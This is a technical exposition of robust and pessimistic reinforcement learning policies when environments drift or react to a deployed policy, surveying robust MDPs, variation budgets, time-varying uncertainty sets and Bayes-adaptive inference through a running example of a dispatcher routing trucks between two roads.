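# Robust and Pessimistic Policies in Environments That Drift or React After Deployment

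## Fixed uncertainty sets and two ways the world leaves them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. A robust policy is a decision rule that does as well as possible in the worst of several environments its designers think plausible. A pessimistic policy rests on a related idea. When the designers have little past data on an option, they value it at the low end of what the data allow. Both approaches address the risk that a policy that does well in a simulator can fail badly in use after quite small changes in the task or the dynamics. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) consider this risk most pressing in fields such as robotics, autonomous driving, clinical trials and financial investment.

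Designers choose the range of plausible environments before deploying the policy. The environment may then change for reasons unrelated to the policy, or because people, machines and markets respond to it. The policy's protection is guaranteed only while the environment is within that range.

### The decision model

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which operations researchers developed in the late 1940s and 1950s, often to manage inventories. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and a transition kernel, written P, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of choosing each action.

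The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face amount, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, so a factor of 0.99 corresponds to looking about a hundred steps ahead. The best achievable value in each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

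V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and the sum runs over all next states s′. The value of a state is the highest total that any available action gives when its immediate reward is added to the discounted value of the next state.

A small invented example will illustrate each idea. A software agent dispatches a large fleet of trucks from a depot, sending a share x of them by a main road and the rest by a side road. Each truck arrives either on time, for a reward of 1, or late, for a reward of 0, and then returns to the depot. The kernel is therefore determined by two numbers, the probability of arriving on time by each road. The value of any fixed share x is proportional to the fleet's overall on-time rate, which is x times the main-road rate plus (1 − x) times the side-road rate, so we can compare policies by that rate.

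### The uncertainty set

The agent has to estimate the two rates from records. Suppose the fleet sent a fifth of its trucks by the main road (x = 0.2) during the months on record, and the records give on-time rates of 0.90 for the main road and 0.80 for the side road, each with a margin of error of 0.05. Grand-Clément (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, objects to treating such estimates as exact and solving the MDP, because value depends on the kernel in a complicated way and a policy that is best under the estimated kernel may do poorly under another kernel close to it.

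A robust MDP replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set, U, which contains every kernel the designers want the policy to withstand. They usually centre the set on the estimated kernel and include every kernel within a certain distance of it, called the radius. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to measure that distance, including interval MDPs, which put a margin around each probability, and L₁-MDPs, which limit the total deviation of a whole distribution over next states. The two-road problem is an interval MDP with a radius of 0.05, so its set holds every kernel with a main-road rate between 0.85 and 0.95 and a side-road rate between 0.75 and 0.85. A designer can also vary the radius from one transition to the next, with a narrower margin where there are more observations.

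With R(π, P) for the value of policy π under kernel P, the robust objective is:

maximise over policies π the minimum over kernels P in U of R(π, P)

The literature often describes this as a game between the agent and an imaginary adversary, usually called nature. The agent picks a policy, and nature then picks the kernel in U that is worst for that policy. The agent anticipates this response when choosing its policy.

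Rectangularity determines how much freedom the adversary has. An uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular if the adversary picks the probabilities for each state-action pair independently. It is s-rectangular if choices for different states are independent but choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. Suilen and colleagues illustrate the difference with three small sets. In the first, which is (s, a)-rectangular, three unknown probabilities vary independently between 0.1 and 0.9. In the second, one probability must be twice another that belongs to a different action in the same state, so the set is only s-rectangular. The third also links probabilities across states, so it is neither. For convex sets, computing the worst-case value of a given policy takes polynomial time with either kind of rectangularity and is NP-hard in general without either.

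The margins on the two roads are independent, so the set for the fleet is (s, a)-rectangular, and the adversary may place both roads at their low ends together. That can be more cautious than the facts require. If traffic only ever shifted between the roads, so that each point lost on one was a point gained on the other, the worst case for the old mix of x = 0.2 would be an on-time rate of 0.79. With independent margins it is 0.77. Designers often accept the extra caution because it makes the problem solvable one state and one action at a time, through the robust Bellman equation:

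V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }

The only change from the ordinary equation is the inner minimum, where U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions the adversary may choose from for that state-action pair. As in an ordinary MDP, each application of the right-hand side multiplies the error by at most γ, whatever the initial guess at V.

Suilen and colleagues describe a simple way to compute the inner minimum for interval sets. The procedure sorts the next states from least to most valuable, gives each its lowest permitted probability, and then assigns the remaining probability in that order, up to each state's upper limit. On the main road, the lowest permitted probabilities are 0.05 for late and 0.85 for on time. The remaining 0.10 all goes to late arrival, whose upper limit is 0.15, so the worst-case on-time rate is 0.85. The same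 steps give 0.75 for the side road. If a share x of the trucks takes the main road, the worst-case rate is 0.75 + 0.10x, which is highest at x = 1. The robust choice is therefore to send every truck by the main road, with a promised on-time rate of at least 0.85.

A cautious method can still put the whole fleet on one road. Grand-Clément shows that an (s, a)-rectangular problem always has an optimal robust policy that takes a single action in each state, so mixing actions gives no more protection than the best single action. The method guards against errors in the estimated rates, but its objective does not penalize a policy for being very different from the one that produced the records. Here the share on the main road jumps from 0.2 to 1.

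Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed dataset and cannot experiment, leads to a similar approach by starting from the limits of the data. Chen and colleagues give a case with two options whose true average rewards are 1 and 0, in which a dataset of noisy rewards holds many draws of the better option and a single draw of the worse. An agent that picks the higher observed average loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however large the dataset grows, because the single draw is sometimes high enough to make the worse option look better. A pessimistic agent subtracts from each average a penalty that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, then picks the option with the highest result. Each result is called a lower confidence bound, and is in effect the option's value under the least favourable estimate consistent with the data. Chen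 and colleagues note that other methods make the link to robust MDPs explicit by searching all models statistically consistent with the data for the one with the lowest value. For the fleet, the lower bounds are 0.85 and 0.75, so the pessimistic choice is again the main road. A pessimistic penalty measures how little data there is, while designers of a robust policy may also widen the radius to allow for differences between the training environment and the real one.

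### What the guarantee covers

Let z be the optimal worst-case value and π* a policy that attains it. By the definition of a minimum, R(π*, P) is at least z for every kernel P in U. So if the true kernel is in U throughout deployment, the policy's expected return is at least z, though the return from a single run can be lower.

Designers who build U from data cannot be sure that it contains the true kernel, and Grand-Clément gives the statistical version as an exercise. Suppose the observations come from one true kernel that never changes. Then the floor holds with at least the probability that U contains that kernel. The proof takes a line: whenever the true kernel is in the set, its value cannot be below the minimum over the set. A set that captures the truth 95 per cent of the time thus yields a floor that holds at least 95 per cent of the time. The argument uses the constancy of the kernel,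 since the one that generated the records must also be the one in force when the trucks leave the depot. (Kernels that vary from step to step inside a rectangular set are a milder matter and leave the worst-case value where it was.)

The kernel being in U is sufficient but not necessary for the floor to hold. If the main road improved to 0.97, the kernel would be outside U and the floor would still hold. The guarantee also does not depend on why the kernel takes the value it does. Nature moves second in the game, so the floor holds even if the kernel shifts in response to the policy, as long as it stays in U.

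A policy can meet its floor and still be a poor choice for the actual kernel. The fleet example avoids this problem because every kernel in its set gives the main road at least 0.85 and the side road at most 0.85. Sending the whole fleet down the main road is therefore the best choice, or tied for best, in every environment the designers considered. If it turns out to be a poor choice, the kernel must have left the set.

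### Drift and reaction

A kernel can leave the uncertainty set in two ways, through drift or reaction. Drift is change in the environment that would have happened whatever policy was deployed, such as roadworks, a new housing estate or a hard winter. Reaction is change that the deployed policy causes. The distinction depends on what would have happened under another policy, not on the direction or speed of the change.

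In an MDP, an agent's actions can change the state of its environment, as when a doctor's treatment changes a patient's condition or a dispatched truck leaves the depot. The kernel gives the probabilities of these changes. It is fixed and depends only on the state and action, so two policies that take the same action in the same state face the same transition probabilities. Reaction is different because these probabilities also depend on the policy. For example, if a large fleet slows the road it uses, a truck's chance of arriving on time by the main road depends on how many other trucks the policy has sent the same way.

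A modeller can sometimes turn a reaction back into a change of state by describing the state more fully. If the state includes the number of trucks on the main road, congestion becomes an ordinary consequence of earlier actions under one fixed kernel. This requires someone to anticipate congestion and to have data on it, but the records all come from a period when the main road carried a fifth of the fleet. With the fuller state, a pessimistic method would at least penalise the heavily loaded road because the data contain no observations of it. If the state includes only the depot, the method applies a small penalty because there are many records of the main road.

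Suppose first that the main road's on-time rate drifts down by 0.01 each week, while the side road's stays at 0.80. The main road's rate reaches 0.85, the edge of the set, in week 5, and after that the promised floor no longer holds. Sending every truck by the main road is still the best choice until week 10, when the two rates are equal. After that, the side road is better. A dispatcher who watches the on-time rate therefore has about five weeks to act after the floor fails and before the decision becomes wrong.

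Now suppose that there is no drift but the main road reacts to the fleet. Its on-time rate is 0.96 − 0.3x, so each extra tenth of the fleet lowers it by 0.03. At x = 0.2 the rate is 0.90, which matches the records, and more data at that share would only have narrowed the estimate around 0.90. At x = 1 the rate is 0.66, which is below the floor. The choice is wrong from the first day, because the old mix would have kept an overall rate of 0.82. The main-road rate is now 0.24 from its estimate, nearly five times the radius, and any share above about 0.37 would have put it outside the set.

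| Environment | Main-road rate | Side-road rate | On-time rate, all by main road | On-time rate, old mix (x = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the records | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Worst kernel in the set | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Drift, week 5 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Drift, week 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Drift, week 15 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Reaction, first day | 0.66 at x = 1, 0.90 at x = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

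The main-road rate needs two entries only in the last row. Under drift, the environment has one kernel at any given time, whichever policy is deployed. Under reaction, the kernel depends on the policy. The literature calls a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that its own deployment produces. Sending the whole fleet on the main road is not performatively stable, because the side road's rate of 0.80 is then better.

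Drift and reaction also call for different responses. Twenty-four weeks of drift would also bring the main road down to 0.66, so a dispatcher who looked only at that week's figure could not tell which had caused the drop. If the cause is reaction, returning to the old mix restores the main road to 0.90 and the fleet to 0.82. If it is drift, the main road stays at 0.66 whatever the fleet does. The old mix then yields about 0.77, and the best choice is to send every truck by the side road, which yields 0.80.

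## Planning for the worst while the dynamics change

The fleet's floor of 0.85 holds as long as the true kernel stays in the uncertainty set, and the kernel can change considerably without leaving it. One way to handle change after deployment is therefore to solve an ordinary robust MDP with an uncertainty set large enough to contain every environment that might arise. The theory behind this approach dates from the early 2000s, and it offers more protection than the definition of a robust policy suggests.

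### Fixed and time-varying adversaries

In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish two versions of nature, the adversary in a robust MDP. A static adversary picks one kernel from the uncertainty set and must keep it, while a time-varying adversary may pick a different kernel at every step.

The time-varying adversary can do everything the static one can, so the agent's guaranteed value against it is never higher. If one constant kernel produced the records, designers can build a sound confidence set from them, but Nilim and El Ghaoui consider the finite-horizon game against a static adversary hard to solve. Backward recursion solves the game against a time-varying adversary, but it is difficult to estimate a meaningful confidence set for a kernel that changes over time. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore take the confidence set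 from the static model and solve the time-varying game.

With an infinite horizon and discounted rewards, the agent's guaranteed value is the same against a static adversary and a time-varying one, so this mixture loses nothing. A stationary policy π takes the same action whenever it meets the same state. With an (s, a)-rectangular set, its worst-case value satisfies the robust Bellman equation with the policy's own action in place of the maximum over actions. The inner minimum depends only on the state and on V, neither of which depends on the date, so the distribution that does the most harm on the first visit to a state also does the most harm on every later visit. A time-varying adversary therefore gains nothing by changing its choice. Because the set is rectangular, the worst choices for all the states also form a single kernel in the set, which a static adversary can pick at the start.

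The equivalence fails when the value of the next state depends on the date, as it does near the end of a finite horizon. Suppose a truck has two working days left. Each morning it is free, it draws a short job with probability p and a long job otherwise. A short job takes one day and pays 1. A long job takes two days and pays 3 on completion, so one begun on the last day pays nothing. The designers know only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. On the last day a short job is worth more, so a time-varying adversary sets p to 0.2. On the day before, a long job is worth more, so the adversary sets p to 0.8, and the truck's expected earnings over the two days are 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.56. A static adversary must use the same p on both days, and its most harmful choice, 0.8, gives expected earnings of 2.04.

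Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that with discounting this gap shrinks geometrically, at the rate of the discount factor, as the horizon lengthens. Switching helps the adversary only near the end of the horizon, where discounting is heaviest. The same gap can appear over an infinite horizon if the policy changes with time. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, calls rectangularity "particularly troublesome" in the infinite-horizon setting, but shows that its effects are not serious for a decision maker who uses only stationary policies.

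The equivalence also fails when the probabilities are linked. Suppose again that traffic only shifts between the two roads, and that the fleet uses the main road on odd days and the side road on even days. If a static adversary lowers the on-time rate on one road, it raises the rate on the other by the same amount, so the average stays at 0.85. A time-varying adversary can shift traffic each day onto the road the fleet is using, which lowers the average to 0.80.

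### Drift and reaction inside the set

Where the equivalence holds, Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that their policies tolerate arbitrary changes in the transition probabilities within the given sets. The fleet that sends every truck by the main road keeps its floor of 0.85 whether the road's rate slides from 0.95 to 0.85 over a year or jumps between the two every morning. The dispatcher doesn't need to know how fast the rate changes or what path it takes.

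The floor also holds when the environment reacts to the policy, as long as the reaction stays inside the set, because nature chooses the kernel after the policy. Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that the order of play does not affect the value, so the worst reaction inside the set does no more damage than the worst drift. For the fleet, the set contains a kernel (0.85 for the main road, 0.75 for the side road) under which even a dispatcher who knew the rates in advance could do no better than 0.85. Suppose the main road's rate fell by 0.06, instead of 0.30, as the fleet's share rose from 0 to 1. Moving the share from 0.2 to 1 would then lower the rate from 0.90 to about 0.85, just inside the set, so the floor would still hold.

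The protection also takes little extra computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui use relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, to define the set of possible distributions, and they find the worst one by searching over a single variable. Solving the robust problem takes longer than solving the ordinary one by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

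A robust policy's protection against drift depends on the width of its uncertainty set. Nilim and El Ghaoui build their set from past records, assuming the transition kernel was constant, so its radius measures sampling error. A depot with ten times as many records gets a narrower set and therefore less protection against drift, even though its road conditions are no more stable.

A designer can widen the band to contain the reaction, but that does not always improve the decision. In the fleet example, the band must reach down to 0.66 for the main road. If the designer widens both margins to 0.24, the worst-case rates are 0.66 for the main road and 0.56 for the side road, so the robust choice is still to send every truck by the main road. The guaranteed floor of 0.66 is now correct, but the fleet gets exactly 0.66, while the old mix would have given 0.82. If the designer widens only the main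 road's margin, the robust choice is to send every truck by the side road, which guarantees 0.75 and gives 0.80. That is better than 0.66, but the designer has to know beforehand which road will react.

### Limiting the adversary

A robust policy becomes less conservative if the adversary has fewer options. Limiting only how fast the transition kernel can change does not help in the standard case, because the worst case there can be a kernel that never changes, which satisfies any speed limit. A speed limit starts to matter when the designer also fixes the starting kernel, or when the same few quantities govern many states at once. Some methods instead re-centre the uncertainty set on recent data under a variation budget, an upper limit on total change.

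Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, assume that the environment deviates from its nominal parameters at most D times. The nominal parameters are the best point estimates of each state's rewards and transition probabilities. In a deviation, a state's parameters can take any value in an uncertainty set around the nominal ones. The problem is an ordinary MDP if D = 0, and an ordinary robust MDP, in which the parameters may take their worst values at every step, if D equals the number of steps.

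The difficulty of this problem depends on when nature commits itself. If nature must decide in advance which states will deviate, the problem is NP-hard even when each state's uncertainty set is just a line segment between two points. If nature decides as the process unfolds, and the agent sees after each step whether a deviation occurred, backward recursion solves it. The method adds to the state the number of deviations that nature has left, written d:

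V_t(s, d) = max over actions a of the smaller of:

- the value of a under the nominal parameters, with d deviations still left afterwards
- the lowest value of a over the uncertainty set, with d − 1 left afterwards

When d is 0, only the nominal value remains. The extra variable makes the problem about D times as large. The agent must be able to recognise a deviation after it happens. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter route where a deviation is a storm, which the pilot would easily notice.

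They also offer a rule for choosing D. If deviations at different steps are independent, the designer can calculate how far the total is likely to exceed its expected number. For a hundred days with a 5 per cent chance of a deviation on each, the expected number is 5, and the rule gives D = 11 for 95 per cent confidence. Their simulation, which also assumes independence, has a shop with room for 20 items ordering stock over 100 days. It usually sees about ten customers a day, but on some days a rush brings 20 at once. With D set near the expected number of rushes, the policy earned about as much as one designed for the true chance of a rush. Policies designed for no rushes or for a rush every day both did worse.

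The independence assumption suits rushes and storms, but drift violates it. If the main road loses 0.01 a week, it deviates from its nominal rate every day from the first week, and a budget of 11 runs out in eleven days. In Mannor and colleagues' version for small deviations, a move one fifth of the way to the edge of the set uses one fifth of a unit. The same budget then lasts 24 days. Once the budget is spent, d is 0 and the method plans as if the nominal rates were exact, so the policy stops guarding against deviations when the road has moved furthest from the records. Covering a reaction that lasts as long as the policy does would require D to equal the whole horizon, which restores the ordinary robust MDP.

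### A set that widens with time

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent knows the current transition kernel and rewards, which they call a snapshot, but not how these will evolve. They limit the speed of change by assuming that the evolution is Lipschitz continuous in time, meaning that the change between two dates is at most a constant times the time between them. The constant is L_p for the transition probabilities and L_r for the rewards. They give a glider in shifting air currents and a vehicle in changing traffic as examples of problems where such a limit is realistic.

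They measure change in the probabilities by the Wasserstein distance, W₁. This is the smallest amount of work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work means probability moved times the distance it travels. If "late" and "on time" are one unit apart, the distance between two on-time rates is simply their difference. Seen from today, t₀, the uncertainty set for a later date t contains every kernel and every expected reward that satisfy

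W₁(p_t(· | s, a), p_t₀(· | s, a)) ≤ L_p · |t − t₀| and |R_t(s, a) − R_t₀(s, a)| ≤ (L_p + L_r) · |t − t₀|

The set is therefore a ball around today's snapshot whose radius grows in proportion to the time elapsed. This is looser than the original assumption, which also limits the change from one date to the next, so the adversary could now jump from one side of the set to the other in a single step. Lecarpentier and Rachelson accept the looser set because the exact problem is too hard to search.

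They give a formula for the worst kernel in the ball. It mixes today's distribution with one that puts all its probability on the least valuable next state, written p_sat:

p̂ = (1 − λ) · p_t₀ + λ · p_sat, with λ = L_p · |t − t₀| / W₁(p_sat, p_t₀), or 1 if that is smaller

On the main road, the rate is 0.90 today and can change by at most 0.01 a week. After three weeks, λ is 0.03 / 0.90, or one thirtieth, and the worst-case rate is 0.87. The formula is exact when there are only two possible next states, but it can miss the worst case when there are more. Suppose two next states each have probability 0.5 and value 1, and the worst state has value 0 and is at distance 1 from one of them and 10 from the other. With a radius of 0.5, the formula lowers the expected value from 1 to about 0.91. Moving all the probability from the nearer state to the worst one also uses the full radius but lowers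 the value to 0.5.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson's algorithm, risk-averse tree search, builds a tree from the present state in which the agent's choices alternate with the environment's responses. It picks the action with the highest value at each of the agent's nodes, and the worst kernel and reward in the ball for that date at each of the environment's nodes. It stops at a fixed depth and estimates the remaining value there. The agent then takes the best first action, receives a new snapshot and starts again. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the depth, and they describe the method as computationally intensive.

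They tested it on a small grid with a goal on each side of the starting point. Reaching either goal gives a reward of 1, and falling into a hole gives −1. The right-hand goal is closer, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth more. At the start, every move goes where the agent intends. Later, moves to the left or right begin to slip up or down, and the probability of each slip rises to as much as 0.45. The parameter ε sets where this happens. At 0 only the left-hand bridge becomes slippery, and at 1 only the right-hand one does. They set L_p to 1 and the search depth to 6, and ran 96 episodes of at most ten steps.

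The tree search always set off to the left, because a slip on the way to the right could substantially reduce its return. A planner that treated each snapshot as permanent always set off to the right. Its returns were high when ε was 0 and low when ε was 1, while those of the tree search varied much less. Lecarpentier and Rachelson also compared average returns over the worst 5 per cent of episodes. The tree search did better on this measure than even a planner that knew how the grid would change, because that planner maximised the overall average. When the left-hand bridge was the one that failed, though, the tree search had still gone left, which was the wrong side. The evidence comes from one small grid designed to contain this trade-off, and its bridges change over time regardless of what the agent does.

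In the fleet example, replanning from fresh snapshots handles slow drift better than computing a robust policy once. If the main road's on-time rate falls by 0.01 a week, a dispatcher who replans each week finds the two roads equal in week 10 and switches to the side road. The growing ball has little effect on that decision, because it lowers both roads' worst-case rates by the same amount. It also makes distant plans very pessimistic, and by week 90 the main road's worst-case on-time rate is zero.

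The same procedure can become unstable when the environment reacts to the policy. Sending every truck by the main road immediately cuts that road's rate to 0.66, a fall that would have taken 24 weeks under the assumed limit. The side road looks better in the next snapshot, so the fleet moves there. The main road then recovers to 0.96, and the fleet moves back after the following snapshot. The fleet's rate alternates between 0.66 and 0.80, averaging 0.73, while the old mix would have kept it at 0.82.

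### Limits on physical parameters

Rectangular sets allow combinations that no physical system could produce. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin et al., 2024) illustrates this with a pendulum. Its mass and rod length determine its behaviour in every state, yet a rectangular adversary can change both sharply from one instant to the next. The paper instead describes the kernel with a few parameters, ψ, shared by all states and actions, and requires that ψ change by at most L at each step. This model suits a rod that gradually wears or traffic that builds up across a town.

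The limit makes the adversary's options depend on where ψ stands now. Zouitine and colleagues restore a fixed set of options by adding ψ to the state and letting the adversary choose the step b, with ‖b‖ ≤ L:

V(s, ψ) = max over actions a of min over b of { r(s, a) + γ · Σ p_{ψ+b}(s′ | s, a) V(s′, ψ + b) }

They prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges, without needing rectangularity. But the agent must be able to observe ψ, which is often unrealistic, so they train three kinds of agent. The oracle sees ψ, the stacked agent sees the previous state and action as a clue to ψ, and the plain agent sees only the current state. The convergence proof covers only the oracle.

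For the other two they prove that the robust value changes by at most L′ per step, where L′ = γL_P/(1 − γ)² + L_r/(1 − γ), and L_P and L_r bound the per-step change in the kernel and the rewards, respectively. At a discount factor of 0.99, L_P = 0.001 gives L′ = 9.9 even if the rewards stay fixed. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total return cannot exceed 100, so after about ten steps the bound is no tighter than this limit. The case for the two practical versions therefore depends on experiments.

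The experiments used five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, each with three uncertain parameters such as ground friction and torso mass. Zouitine and colleagues rescaled each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and set L to 0.001. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, just long enough for a parameter to cross its whole range. They added the limit to M2TD3 and RARL, two existing methods for training an agent against an adversary. They also compared TD3, an ordinary learning algorithm trained at the default parameters, and domain randomization, which trains on randomly drawn parameters with no adversary.

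For the hardest test, they trained a new adversary against each finished agent, with the same limit of 0.001 per step. They also tested each agent at 1,000 fixed parameter settings spread across the range and recorded the worst and average results. The table gives average scores over the five robots, scaled so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Agent | Worst slow change | Worst constant parameters | Average over constant parameters |
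|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M2TD3 with limit, plain | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| M2TD3 with limit, stacked | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| M2TD3 with limit, oracle | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

Under slow change, the plain agent trained with the limit improved on TD3 by nearly three times as much as standard M2TD3 did. Domain randomization also beat M2TD3 and matched the limited version of RARL, which scored 1.46. Training against an unrestricted adversary therefore produced a policy too cautious for this test, and an agent trained without an adversary could do better.

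Zouitine and colleagues then changed the parameters by fixed rules. In the linear test, the parameters moved in a straight line from a random starting point to a corner of the set over an episode. On the Hopper, a one-legged robot, M2TD3 scored 970, ordinary TD3 scored 1,722 and the stacked agent scored 2,714. In the cosine test, where the parameters rose and fell periodically, the same three agents scored 938, 1,317 and 1,734 on the Hopper. The random test allowed steps of up to 0.1, a hundred times the limit in training. Among agents that could not see ψ, the best one trained with the limit beat every standard method on all five robots in the cosine test and on four of the five in each of the linear and random tests. The exception in the linear test was the four-legged Ant, where domain randomization scored 7,713 and the best agent trained with the limit scored 7,675.

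The limit reduced protection in some cases. On the Ant, the worst result over constant parameters was 2,323 for M2TD3 and −271 for the plain agent trained with the limit, which was no better than TD3. The average of 1.02 in the table does not show this because gains on other robots offset it. Scores also varied considerably between the ten training runs. A designer who expects the parameters to settle at an extreme value and stay there may still prefer the unrestricted adversary.

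### Who supplies the limit

Each of these methods requires a person to supply at least one number. Mannor and colleagues' method needs D, Lecarpentier and Rachelson's needs L_p and L_r, and Zouitine and colleagues' needs L and the range of the parameters. In the MuJoCo worst-case test, the experimenters used the same limit for training and testing, so the agents faced change at exactly the speed they had prepared for. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the parameters are known during training and stay within the chosen range, and that robustness may degrade outside it.

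Designers can estimate the limit on drift from data. An engineer can measure how fast a rod wears, and a dispatcher can check how much a road's on-time rate has changed from month to month in past years. If conditions start to change faster than before, the limit will be too low, but the next few measurements will show this.

Records made under a single policy do not help set the speed limit when the environment reacts to the policy. Without drift, a dispatcher who estimated the limit from the fleet's records would have set it close to zero, but the rate would have fallen by 0.24 on the first day of the new policy. To choose a useful limit, the dispatcher needs to know how the fleet's share affects the road, and so needs data from days with other shares or an uncertainty set that depends on the decision.

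## Treating change as a hidden variable to be inferred

The planning methods above guard against the worst kernel in a set without inferring which kernel is in force. A deployed agent usually receives some evidence about which one it is. If the main road enters a bad spell, trucks start to arrive late, and a dispatcher who notices can move the fleet to the side road until the spell ends.

One way to formalise this is to attribute every change to an unobserved variable w, called the hidden context. The transition kernel becomes T(s′ | s, a, w), the probability of next state s′ given the state, action and context. When w changes, the environment appears to the agent to have changed, but the function T stays the same. If the modeller includes w in the state and describes how w changes, the problem becomes a single MDP with a fixed kernel and a state that the agent only partly observes, known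 as a partially observable MDP. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* that all non-stationary MDPs are special cases of partially observable MDPs, so on this view handling drift requires a good way to infer w but no separate theory.

Partially observable MDPs are very hard to solve in general, so researchers restrict how the hidden variable w can change. The simplest restriction is that w stays constant.

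### Hidden parameters and beliefs

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) defines a hidden-parameter MDP as a family of MDPs that share their states, actions and rewards, and whose transition kernels differ only through a few parameters, such as the weight and length of a bat the agent has to swing. These parameters, w, are drawn at the start of each task and stay fixed until the next one, and the agent knows when a new task begins. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris point out that the hidden part of the state then has no dynamics, which makes it much easier to infer. *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, Konidaris and colleagues, 2017) used the same model to plan HIV treatment for simulated patients with different physiologies. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020)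 lets the rewards depend on hidden parameters as well.

A Bayes-adaptive MDP adds a rule for acting while w is still uncertain. The agent keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible context, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every transition:

b′(w) = b(w) · T(s′ | s, a, w) / Σ over all contexts v of b(v) · T(s′ | s, a, v)

Lee, Choudhury and colleagues (2018), in *Bayes-CPACE*, then treat the pair (s, b) as the state. Its Bellman equation is

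V(s, b) = max over actions a of { r(s, b, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) }

where r and P are averages over the contexts, weighted by the belief.

Suppose trucks on the main road arrive on time with probability 0.9 when the road is in a good mode and 0.6 when it is in a bad mode. The road is in the bad mode a tenth of the time, so a dispatcher who keeps a belief about the mode starts with a probability of 0.1 on the bad one. On the side road, trucks arrive on time with probability 0.80 in both modes. A robust policy for these two modes would use the side road from the start, because the main road's worst case is 0.6. The dispatcher starts on the main road, where the expected rate is 0.87.

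The first truck comes in late, which has probability 0.4 in the bad mode and 0.1 in the good one. The belief in the bad mode becomes

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.13 = 0.31

A second late truck raises it to 0.64 by the same rule.

| Evidence from the main road | Belief in the bad mode | Expected main-road rate | Better road for the next truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.87 | Main |
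| One late | 0.31 | 0.81 | Main |
| Two late | 0.64 | 0.71 | Side |
| Two late, then one on time | 0.54 | 0.74 | Side |

After two late arrivals, the side road is better for the next truck, but trucks sent there give no information about the main road. If w is fixed, the belief that the main road is in its bad mode stays at 0.64, so a dispatcher who looks only one truck ahead never goes back to it, even though it is in its good mode with probability 0.36.

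The Bayes-adaptive equation avoids this trap without a separate rule for exploration, because the value of an action includes the value of the beliefs it can lead to. For example, the dispatcher could send trucks one at a time by the main road, switch to the side road at the first late arrival, and stay on the main road for good after four on-time arrivals in a row. It takes four to bring the belief in the bad mode below one third, the point at which the two roads are equally good. Compared with always using the side road, this trial loses about 0.15 on-time arrivals in expectation and gains about 0.007 for each truck sent afterwards, so it is worthwhile if at least 23 trucks follow it.

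The drawback of this approach is the amount of computation it requires. Lee and colleagues call the exact optimal policy intractable because the number of states in the belief problem grows exponentially with the number of contexts.

A policy that maximises expected return can also do very badly in a rare context. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) consider an automated taxi service that starts each morning without knowing which roads are busy. They maximise the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. They prove that this average equals the expected return against an adversary who can alter the prior over kernels and the transition probabilities, as long as no history becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. At α = 0.05, the adversary can make a bad day up to 20 times as likely. An agent can therefore infer the context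 and still plan against a limited adversary.

### Contexts that move

Lee and colleagues hold the context w constant throughout an episode, for simplicity. Every observation is then evidence about the same w, so the belief becomes more precise as observations accumulate. If w can change, some of that evidence becomes outdated. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of models that adapt from the history in their input without changing their parameters, describes the problem in this case as determining which of the accumulated evidence is still valid for choosing actions.

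After 100 trucks on a good road, with 90 on time and 10 late, the road filter's belief in the bad mode is below one in ten billion. If the road then turns bad, the filter needs on average nearly 80 more trucks to bring that belief back above one third. It recovers faster if it allows for a switch before each update. If the mode changes with probability h between one truck and the next, the belief b in the bad mode first becomes (1 − h)b + h(1 − b). With h = 0.01, the belief settles near 0.03 during a long run of on-time arrivals, and the filter reacts to a bad spell after about eight trucks. It also raises more false alarms, since two late arrivals in a row are now enough to send the fleet to the side road.

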